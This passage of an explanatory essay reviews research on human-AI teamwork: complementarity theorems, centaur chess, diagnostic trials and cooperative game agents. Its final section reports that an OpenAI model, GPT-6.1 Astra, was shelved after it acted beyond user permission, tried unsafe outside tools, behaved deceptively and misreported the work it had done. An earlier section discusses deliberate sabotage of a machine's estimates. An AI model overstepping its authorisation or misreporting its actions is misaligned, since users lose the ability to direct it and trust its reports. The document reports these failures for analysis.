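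More trust in the machine isn't always better. When the machine is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, a sceptical person double-counts that shared information less than a trusting one, and so gives a more accurate answer. The right level of trust depends on the machine's precision and how much its information overlaps with the person's, and someone in the middle of a job is unlikely to know either.

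In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask how a perfectly rational person can use a machine's advice if they know how accurate their own estimates are and how often the machine's estimates resemble them, but not how closely the machine's estimates track the truth. A scientist who asks a language model to predict the results of experiments is in roughly this situation, since predictions are easy to get and experiments are expensive. The person wants a way to use the advice that is guaranteed to be no worse than ignoring it, and better at least some of the time.

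If the machine's errors are unrelated to the person's, or tend to go in the opposite direction, such a rule exists as long as the machine's estimates have some minimum covariance with the truth. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the covariance between their errors must also be smaller than that minimum multiplied by the share of the person's estimates that is noise. Taking advice of unknown quality is therefore harder to justify for a more accurate person. The covariance between the errors must be less than half the minimum for a person whose estimates are half noise, and less than a tenth of it for an expert whose estimates are a tenth noise.

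Byun and Wilder then compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors did tend to go in the same direction. Prompting a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Their guarantee is also only that the person will do better with the advice than without it. If the machine is much stronger, the guarantee could hold and the person could still do worse than the machine.

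### The "no free lunch" theorem

People often combine two opinions with a simple rule, such as going with whoever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that no such rule is safe on its own.

The theorem covers two or more agents, human or machine, who answer yes-or-no questions and whose only aim is to get as many right as possible. Each agent gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes, meaning that when it gives 70%, the answer is yes 70% of the time. A collaboration strategy is a fixed rule, with no randomness, that uses only these probabilities to choose yes or no.

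Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent in every possible set of cases. That is a very low bar. They prove that the only strategies to clear it are non-collaborative ones, which always follow the same agent. Such a strategy may depart from its chosen agent only when another agent is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1. (If the chosen agent's probability is exactly 50%, the strategy must always give the same answer, which makes no difference to its accuracy.)

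These 160 invented cases show how a sensible rule can fail. The percentages are each partner's confidence in its own answer, and the answers in every row are split evenly between yes and no.

| Cases | Machine's confidence | Person's confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in which they agree | 80% | 70% | Both right in 56 |
| 70 in which they agree | 60% | 55% | Both right in 34 |
| 10 in which they disagree | 80% | 55% | Person right in all 10 |
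| 20 in which they disagree | 60% | 70% | Machine right in all 20 |

Both partners are calibrated. For example, the machine is right in 56 (80%) of the 70 cases where it is 80% confident, and accuracy matches confidence at the other levels too. Overall, the machine is right in 110 cases and the person in 100. Following whoever is more confident gives only 90 right answers, because in this set the more confident partner is wrong every time they disagree. Averaging the two probabilities also gives 90.

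Calibration describes each partner alone. The machine's 80% is accurate over all the cases in which it is 80% confident, but quite wrong for the ten in which the person disagrees. The proof relies on this difference. For any rule that sometimes goes against an agent, Peng and colleagues construct a set of cases in which doing so is a mistake, then mix such sets until the rule does worse than every agent.

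Records of how these two had done in the past would show that the less confident partner was right whenever they disagreed. Following that partner would give 120 right answers, more than either achieves alone. Complementarity was therefore possible, but nobody could have found it from the probabilities alone. The theorem shows that a team needs some further knowledge, not that teams must fail. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds that have worked elsewhere. One is assurance that the partners' judgements are independent, as in the classic argument that a jury's majority outperforms a single juror. The other is data on how the partners' answers, taken together, relate to the outcomes.

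Such data can also show which cases to give to the machine and which to people. Under the best policy in the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI system decided alone when its confidence was high, and people decided the uncertain cases after seeing its prediction. Showing them the prediction added negligible benefit beyond that of dividing the cases.

The exception for certainty matters more for a stronger machine than it may appear to, because it allows the machine to decide everything except obvious mistakes, which a person overrides. A controller who knows that a runway is closed can correctly reject a plan to land on it, even if the controller is bad at planning and however confident the machine is. But 95% certainty is not enough, since the person might override the machine in exactly the 5% of cases where the person is wrong. The person must also be right to feel certain, and people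 often are not.

The theorem also doesn't rule out improvement when a partner gives reasons. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between worker and machine using only the worker's stated confidence and the machine's record on the question. With Llama-3.1-8b, this rule did slightly worse than the actual workers. Kong and colleagues think the workers gained by reading the model's answer and judging its reasoning, which no rule based on confidence alone can do. Changing the scoring can also avoid the theorem's limit. Under squared error, as in the model of Amin and colleagues, an average of the two probabilities is never worse than the worse partner, but it can still be worse than a far better machine working alone.

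### Goals and sabotage

All of these results are about accuracy. They assume that there is one right answer, that the person and the machine are both trying to find it, and that the machine's errors are not deliberate.

The model doesn't cover choices like the one between fuel and safety near Dallas, where there was no hidden quantity to estimate. Anita Williams Woolley, quoted in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, wants people to provide "context, judgment, and accountability" in such teams. The model can easily represent context as cues that only the person has, but it can't represent accountability. A threshold based on squared error therefore can't show when giving up accountability would be acceptable.

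Sabotage can reverse the model's result. The machine with a precision of 2.0 does better alone (0.333) than with the person (0.363), but this can change if somebody secretly shifts all its estimates in one direction. When the machine decides alone, two-thirds of the shift ends up in the final answer. The assisted human gives the machine's estimate a weight of only one-half, so half of the shift gets through. Once the shift exceeds about 0.39 of a day, roughly half the size of the machine's ordinary error, the assisted human is the better choice again. The person's stubbornness, which reduced accuracy when the estimates were sound, now limits the damage. It only dilutes the shift, because the person in the model never notices that anything is wrong.

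## What happened to teams once the machine became the better performer?

Chess players were among the first people to work with machines that outperformed them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine, a program that evaluates positions and suggests moves. Players call a person working with an engine a centaur.

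In judging such teams it is easy to confuse two results, which Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, write as simple differences. If P stands for performance:

gain over the person = P(team) − P(person)

gain over the better partner = P(team) − max(P(person), P(machine))

Complementarity means that the team performs better than its better member would alone. A club player who copies every move from a chess engine plays far better than they would alone, but no better than the engine. Much of the evidence on human–machine teams measures only the improvement over the person alone.

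### Two amateurs and three computers

By 2005 the best machines were beating grandmasters comfortably. That June, Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, played Michael Adams, then ranked seventh in the world. Hydra won five of the six games and drew the other, according to *The Year 2005 in Review*.

The same month, two amateurs won an online "freestyle" chess tournament. The rules allowed any kind of help and gave each side an hour for the game plus 15 seconds a move. About 50 teams from twenty countries played in the qualifier, and grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined at the next stage, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. Two Hydra machines, running on 16 and 32 processors, also entered but failed to reach the quarter-finals.

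The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some of their opponents were grandmasters rated about 1,000 points higher. Without computers, a player with that advantage would expect to win almost every game. In the final, Cramton and Stephen won 2.5 to 1.5 against a Russian grandmaster who also had computers and a strong colleague.

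They described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers and mainly two engines, Shredder and Fritz. For each move they usually picked up to three candidates, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They then divided the lines between themselves and compared the engines' evaluations of anything promising. They credited their success partly to knowing how each engine evaluated certain kinds of position. They also thought they could see past the "horizon effect", an engine's failure to account for whatever lies just beyond the depth it has searched.

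The third game of the final, which they won, shows what they contributed. They steered it into an opening that Stephen had tried out in hundreds of games between engines, and on move 16 they played an idea he had found in a correspondence game some months earlier. On move 23 nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but they moved their queen to force their opponent to misplace his own queen before he could advance in the centre.

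So the amateurs had information that their engines lacked, which is when the model of Amin and colleagues predicts that a weaker partner will help. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's broader conclusion that a "weak human plus machine plus better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong human with a machine and a worse process.

One tournament is weak evidence for that. Luck can decide a four-game final, although ChessBase reports that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth event in the series, so it was probably not all luck. The beaten finalists were also people using engines. The result is therefore good evidence that two amateurs used engines better than grandmasters did, but much weaker evidence about how the same engines would have done by themselves.

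According to a more direct story on chess forums, the correspondence player Arno Nickel beat Hydra 2.5 to 0.5 in 2005 using a PC and shop-bought software. The version in *What is the longest game ever played in Correspondence in ICCF Championship?* adds that Hydra would have won every game against the PC software alone. The argument that Nickel contributed to the win depends on this claim, but the account offers no games to support it.

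### The engines catch up

Two years later, a computer with no human partner was a serious contender in the sixth freestyle event, which drew 112 participants. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that the 32-processor machine, called Mission Control, finished first in the stage before the final. It came sixth in the ten-player final. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the winner was Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, who played with his wife, an international master.

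Placings in a few short events are weak evidence, so the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to examine 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle teams accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. But the teams' errors were, on average, slightly larger than the computers'.

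The two measures may disagree because of how the teams worked. A team that prefers moves on which several engines agree will tend to match another engine, whether or not those moves are better. The error measure reflects playing strength better, but it is a little unfair to the teams because many of the best machine performances came from matches with much more thinking time. On this evidence, the human partners contributed little in those years, and possibly nothing.

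In *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) asked instead which people do well once everyone has an engine. They followed 112 players through three kinds of tournament up to 2017: conventional chess, centaur chess, and engine chess, where people choose and tune the engine but do not intervene in its moves. The players' average rating was a little over 1800, and their engines averaged about 3155.

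Krakowski and colleagues found that in conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation in the sample) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. This advantage almost disappeared in centaur games. Skill with engines, measured by earlier results in such events, mattered instead, and a player with one standard deviation more of it was 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. Strong chess players were no better at using engines than others. Draws made up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games.

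This is careful evidence that people differ in how well they work with an engine, but it does not show that they improve on the engine's own play. Every centaur in the data played against another centaur, so the figures would look the same if the more successful people merely spoiled their engine's moves less often than others did.

### Does a person still help today?

Correspondence chess is the best place to look, because its international federation permits engines and players have days to think about a move. Several players insist that they still contribute. One contributor to *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* describes players who search opening books for a mistake and then lure opponents into it. Another, in the forum thread *Correspondence ICCF Champion Vs Top Engine ?*, says that engines still misjudge some openings, though such openings have become rare. In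 *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, a member argues that engines play little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while people can use the extra time.

These are anecdotes from people with a stake in the answer, and the results do little to test them. In the same discussion, one player recalls a recent tournament with 54 draws and one decisive game. If an engine can draw from nearly any sound position, good human guidance will affect the result only on the rare occasions when an opponent makes a mistake. Players also own different computers, so faster hardware may have helped a champion win. A fair test would match a strong player using an engine against the same engine alone, on the same machine and for the same number of hours, over many games from openings lopsided enough to produce winners. Until somebody publishes such a match, it remains unproven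 that a person adds strength to a top engine, and the draws suggest that any advantage rarely wins a game.

A simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) gives some reason to think that a weaker partner can still contribute to a team. It paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human chess moves, with Leela, a far stronger engine. Maia's moves were sometimes better than Leela's, so the two had considerable potential to complement each other. A network trained to recognise when to choose Maia's move over Leela's did so better than a chess expert.

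Ciancarini and Pareschi interpret this history as a shift in where people are useful. In early advanced chess, the human supplied strategy and the engine checked tactics. Later, the human chose and configured engines and decided which lines to analyze for longer. A person who intervenes in a much stronger engine's choice of move is more likely to make it worse than better. So directability remains more useful for goals and preparation than for single moves.

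### A hundred experiments, then four hundred papers

Chess might be a special case, since both partners see the whole board. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) took a wider view, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI system alone and the two together.

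Teams did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, so a g of 0.5 means a gap of half a standard deviation.

The average combines two opposite results. Teams outperformed both partners by 0.46 when people were better than the machine to begin with, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues single out one set of experiments that shows this pattern clearly, because the task changed while the method, the pool of participants and the machine's accuracy stayed the same.

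| Task | People alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and machine had made their errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. Working with the machine, people achieved more than half of the possible gain on the birds. On the reviews they achieved none of it and did slightly worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. Bainbridge made much the same assumption about plant operators in 1983. These figures give it some support, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

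The method makes the overall result look slightly worse than it is. It compares each team with whichever partner scored higher in the experiment, and because a high score is partly luck, that standard is a little too high. This bias is present whether the person or the machine scored higher, so it cannot explain the gap between +0.46 and −0.54.

A more important limit is that in over 95% of these systems, the person saw the machine's advice and then made the final choice. The split therefore describes one arrangement, in which the weaker partner has the final say over the stronger one's work, and provides little evidence about others. Only three experiments assigned people and the machine separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive, at 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

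Results also depended on the kind of task. Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing among fixed options (g = −0.27). They did somewhat better when producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = +0.19), though this effect was not clearly different from zero. The machine's explanations and statements of confidence had no significant effect on whether teams beat the better partner, which gives reason to doubt that observability alone will repair such teams.

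Most of the machines in these studies were older classifiers and prediction programs, so the evidence is dated in that respect. There was also a hint of improvement over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

The improvement has not continued in studies of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a review that AI agents carry out and update as new papers appear. The review covers an almost entirely different set of experiments and reaches much the same result.

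| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Machines studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that teams are getting worse. It is well within the uncertainty of both figures, and the later figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The last row for 2026 is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments. The review has no measurement of the machine alone for more than nine-tenths of its results.

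In the newer review, teams in which people and machine handled different parts of the job gained more over the person alone and also did better relative to the stronger partner. Teams that received explanations also gained more over the person alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these links as exploratory, since they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

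Relying on AI agents to read the literature adds some risk. Humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from another company, agreed with 90% of the first system's decisions about abstracts and 83% of its decisions about full papers. The review also includes only peer-reviewed work, so the machines it covers lag behind those people use now.

### Doctors and diagnosis

Medicine ought to favour the team. Doctors are highly trained, and they can examine the patient. Yet the early trials were discouraging.

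In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, varying whether the radiologists saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the system did not use. The history improved diagnoses, but on average the predictions did not. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and did not account for how much the predictions overlapped with their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the machine, not both.

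*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with their usual reference works, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

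Three studies from 2025 found larger benefits. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff and colleagues gave 20 clinicians difficult published cases and counted how often their lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues tested 70 clinicians with a version of GPT built for collaboration, which produced its own assessment, compared it with the clinician's and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. In another study by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, 92 physicians decided how to manage a patient's treatment and tests.

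The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over clinicians with their usual resources, such as reference works and search engines.

| Trial | Machine alone | Clinicians with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | +16 | +2 |
| McDuff and colleagues | +15 | +7 |
| Everett and colleagues | +15 | +10 when the machine gave its opinion first, +7 when it gave it second |
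| Goh and colleagues, management | +7 | +6.5 |

The clinicians did not improve on the machine in any row. The share of its advantage that they used ranged from about an eighth in the first trial to nearly all of it in the last. In the trial by Everett and colleagues and in the management trial, the remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. All four trials tested models from 2023 or 2024, so they do not show how large the gap is with 2026 models.

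Reviews of the wider field agree on the direction, but the evidence is uncertain. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies by June 2025. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, and their pooled result was compatible with anything from a severe decline to a thirtyfold improvement. In two studies that used combined tests of diagnosis and management, clinicians with a model scored about five points higher. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians with a model did not always beat it. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a larger synthesis of 52 clinical studies covering medical AI more broadly, likewise found that teams rarely outperformed both partners.

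### Why the results differ

Lack of training probably explains part of the physicians' poor showing in the first GPT-4 trial. They received no instruction in how to question the model, while the score for GPT-4 alone came from a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. Some of the 16-point gap therefore reflected a difference in skill at using the model. Clinicians made better use of the tool that Everett and colleagues built, which removed much of the need for such skill by organising the exchange itself. The trials used different cases and scoring, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the chess results, where skill with the engine was separate from skill at the game.

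The order of opinions may also matter. In the 52-study synthesis, clinicians who saw the case and the machine's output together gained more than those who made up their own minds first. Everett and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it was too small to be reliable. Junior clinicians also gained more than senior ones. Deference could explain all of this, because when the machine is usually right, anything that leads people to defer to it will raise the average score. The gain need not involve better judgement, and it doesn't show how the same people would do on cases where the machine is wrong.

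The clinician made the final decision in all of these trials, as a human did in nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024. These trials therefore can't show how a team would perform if the machine made the diagnosis and the clinician could only add facts or object.

The information supplied by the test may matter most. A written case gives both partners the same information, as a chessboard does. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a similar point about research, where people and machines may agree only because both have drawn on the same literature. In the X-ray study, however, the radiologists also had the clinical history, and it helped them. In the language-model trials, somebody had already questioned and examined the patient, ordered the tests and written down what seemed relevant, so "machine alone" meant a machine working from a clinician's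 notes.

*Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, published in 2026 by Bean, Payne and colleagues, compared how language models performed alone and with members of the public using them. Given a complete written scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When nearly 1,300 members of the public acted out the scenarios and consulted the same models, they identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people using whatever source they liked. Users left out important details and did not always take up a correct suggestion. A doctor would have asked better questions than these lay people did, and the written cases leave out that contribution.

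A study in working clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, avoids this problem. Korom and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, examined nearly 40,000 patient visits in 2025. A model read the clinicians' notes as they worked and alerted them when it detected a possible mistake. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study, so an independent replication would be useful. The study had no machine-alone group because the model needed the clinicians' notes.

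## Does greater skill make a machine a better partner?

In the medical trials, language models that outperformed unaided clinicians by similar margins raised their partners' scores by very different amounts. A machine's skill at the task alone doesn't seem to determine how much it helps its partner.

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) separates task work from teamwork. Task work includes finding the options, choosing one and carrying it out. Teamwork engages both parties, as when one asks for the options, approves a choice or reports what happened. A machine could do all the task work unaided and still report it badly. Johnson and colleagues argue that designers should make machines better at supporting the people they work with, because greater independence won't meet challenges such as directability and predictability. Much of this support is optional,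 like a teammate's remark that it has started to rain, but Johnson and colleagues think such extras distinguish great teams from good ones.

### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested the two kinds of skill in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can before the game ends. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it.

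The study compared three agents that learned by trial and error. One practised with copies of itself (self-play), another with a varied population of agents, and the third with a crude imitation of a human player, which Carroll and colleagues had made from recordings of people playing together.

The first two agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. With a simulated person they did much worse, and struggled to match an agent that merely copied human moves. Sixty people then each played with one of the three agents in five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the simulated person scored clearly higher than the other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the remaining two. Overall, chance would rarely produce a difference this large (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent did better than two people playing together.

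The self-play agent failed in rather mundane ways. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, so it waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually expected players to circle in one particular direction, and it kept colliding with people who went the other way until they yielded.

Self-play has produced programs that beat human experts at Go, and Carroll and colleagues explain why the method works in contests but not in cooperation with people. In a contest, an opponent's mistake can only help the program. In one of their examples, a program that prepares for perfect play would get 3 points against a perfect opponent, and it gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the program picks a move that would earn the team 8 points if its partner then made the best choice, but they get only 1 when the partner makes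 a mistake.

The gap between the agents' scores was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned the agents' habits and adapted, for example by avoiding the one route an agent always took when carrying soup. So people's efforts to compensate probably raised the worse partners' scores, as Christoffersen and Woods would expect.

Later studies suggest that designers can train for teamwork separately from skill. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned several ways of sharing a kitchen. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it did better than an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Carroll and colleagues had also guessed that an agent trained to cope with any kitchen might learn more general habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity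 to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) follows a similar idea by varying both partners and kitchens in training. Of the six training methods it tested with 73 people in two kitchens, its own produced the best coordination.

### Accuracy in the wrong place

The cooks had to act together, moment by moment. Many people use a machine more simply, either accepting its answer or working the problem out themselves. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that even then, the most accurate machine may not be the best partner.

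In their model, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points. Solving the problem oneself costs a further λ points in time and effort. A rational person who is right with probability a, and who believes the machine's stated confidence, accepts its answer when that confidence is at least

a − λ / (1 + β)

In the main case, the person is always right (a = 1), λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the threshold is 75%. Below that threshold, the person ignores the machine's answer, so its accuracy makes no difference.

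The invented figures below show the effect over 100 yes-or-no cases. Both machines are right as often as their stated confidence implies.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases at 95% confidence | 40, with 38 right | 60, with 57 right |
| Remaining cases | 60 at 70% confidence, with 42 right | 40 at 55% confidence, with 22 right |
| Accuracy alone | 80% | 79% |
| Team score if the person is always right | 66 | 74 |
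| Team score if the person is right 75% of the time | 60 | 58 |

Machine B is slightly less accurate but saves an infallible person more work. For the weaker person in the last row, the confidence threshold for accepting an answer drops to 50%. A machine's confidence in its preferred answer to a yes-or-no question is never lower than that, so this person should accept every answer, which makes the more accurate machine the better partner. The argument against maximum accuracy no longer applies once the person is weak enough, at least in this simple form of teamwork.

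In simulations without human participants, Bansal and colleagues retrained programs to maximise the team's expected score instead of the programs' own accuracy. On one artificial dataset, a program's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the team's actual score rose from 0.593 to 0.654 per case. But on all four real datasets, which covered lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, the team's actual score fell with both types of program they tried.

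The expected score usually rose, because a right answer counts for more when the program is more confident. For hospital deaths it rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. They also searched exhaustively for better programs on cut-down versions of the real datasets, and the best improvement in actual score was 0.007. They found larger gains with less accurate people, but these were again in the expected score, and they tried nobody below 80% accuracy. The principle is sound, but the study is weak evidence that a less accurate machine would help real decision-makers.

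### Chess programs for a weaker partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) give a clearer demonstration in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. They used Leela, the strong chess engine from the centaur simulation described earlier, and a version of Maia that imitates weak online players, at roughly the 20th percentile.

In "tag team" chess, each side has a strong engine, such as Leela, and a weak one, such as Maia. A coin toss before every move decides which of the two plays it, and they can't consult. A move that would be best if Leela played every turn may therefore be a poor choice if it needs an exact follow-up that Maia won't find.

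Hamade and colleagues built a program that considers who might make the next two moves, one for each side, and picks the move with the best average outcome. The program and its partner, Maia, took 66% of the points against a team of Leela and an identical Maia. In ordinary chess against Leela, the program took only 14%.

The program's advantage came from helping its weak partner play better. The partner's moves lost an average of 3.37 percentage points of winning chance, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, losing an average of 1.37 points compared with 1.16.

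Some of the program's success came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, a skill that wouldn't help a doctor's assistant. This trickery is more obvious in "hand and brain" chess, where the strong engine names a type of piece and the weak one chooses the move. The best program there was Maia with a search of future positions added. It took 60% of the points, although it scored less than 1% against Leela in ordinary chess. It made its partner's moves slightly worse, and apparently won by provoking errors from the opposing team.

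The program also needs a fairly good model of its partner, one that captures the kind of mistakes the partner makes as well as how weak it is. When Hamade and colleagues paired the program with imitations of 23 individual players but gave it only a generic model of players at about the same level, its median score fell to 53%, though it still won reliably with 18 of them. A program that had trained alongside Maia lost when they replaced Maia with an engine of equal strength but a very different style.

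No people played in these experiments, and Hamade and colleagues name trials with human players as the next step. They do offer a practical way to test whether a strong machine's actions make sense to a weaker partner, by checking whether the partner can take over and carry on well. The automation on the icy wing would have failed this test.

### Which of the ten challenges get easier?

In 2019, Johnson and Vera wrote that dogs and two-year-olds were far more capable teammates than the most sophisticated technology in use. They called asking questions, taking instruction and giving explanations "skills uncommon in the AI world". Language models now do all three routinely, which makes several of the ten challenges easier. Others get harder as machines become faster and their plans more difficult to follow. Nobody has measured how all ten change with capability, so the table gives a judgement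 on each, based partly on the experiments above.

| Challenge | With a more capable machine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | Easier to understand, no easier to keep | Keeping to an agreement is a separate skill from grasping it |
| Adequate models | Easier, given the right training | Self-play taught the cooking agents a poor model of people |
| Predictability | Harder | The best action may be one the partner would never consider |
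| Directability | Mixed | People can give orders in plain language, but a capable agent has more ways to exceed them |
| Revealing status and intentions | Mixed | The machine can explain more, but has done more that needs explaining |
| Interpreting signals | Easier | Much of what people want is in their words |
| Goal negotiation | Easier, if the machine treats the goal as open | Skill at reaching a fixed goal can crowd out the partner's |
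| Collaborative planning | Mixed | The machine can revise a plan quickly, but its partner may be unable to carry it on |
| Attention management | Mixed | The machine can judge better what matters, but produces more to look at |
| Cost control | Harder | A fast machine loses more by waiting |

The condition on goal negotiation comes from another kitchen experiment, in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). The game rewarded both onion and tomato soup, but tomato soup took many extra moves. An agent that had practised only with efficient onion cooks spoiled the plan of a human partner who wanted to make tomato soup. The agent's choice was right by the game's score. Greater skill at earning points wouldn't have helped the partner, because the agent needed to recognise the partner's goal and treat it as worth pursuing.

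The share of a job's time spent on coordination depends mostly on how fast the machine works. If a machine stops to ask its partner something and waits five minutes for the answer, the wait adds about 1% to an eight-hour job and 50% to a ten-minute one. The question may be just as useful in both cases, but the faster machine's users will be more tempted to do without it.

Like the cooking agents, language models are better at the task than at teamwork. The models that Bean and colleagues tested handled complete descriptions well but were little help to members of the public.

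Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, blame part of this problem on how developers train models. The usual methods reward single answers that people like. For example, a programmer may prefer finished code to a question about its purpose, even if answering the question would have led to better code later. Chen and colleagues want developers to score whole sequences of joint work instead. They also argue that people find it harder to form an accurate picture of an AI system than of a human colleague, because the differences in speed, memory and scale are larger and the system has no reputation or settled role to guide them. Their paper draws on a workshop of 70 researchers and reports no experiment, so it is not yet clear how much such training would help.

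### Keeping the Basic Compact

The Basic Compact's rule about dropping out suits automation that is about to reach the limit of its ability. A capable agent can also break the compact by continuing past the point its partner agreed to.

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for longer and more complex tasks that it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately report what it had or had not done.

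Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). She said it also fell short in telling users what work it had done. OpenAI's public remarks give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how often these problems occurred or how large the change from the earlier model was.

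Both faults concern teamwork. It is as if Alice, in the convoy, had driven home by a short cut that Bob had ruled out and then told him she took the main road. She knew the way and reached the right house. Bob may not find out that anything went wrong, whereas a driver who gets lost usually can't hide it.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Jain told the Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

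When a less capable agent meets an obstacle, it often just stops, which gives the user a chance to decide what happens next. It therefore observes the compact more or less by accident. A more capable agent can find ways round the obstacle and must work out which of them the user would accept. To stay within the same limits, it needs more judgement or a stronger disposition to stop and ask.

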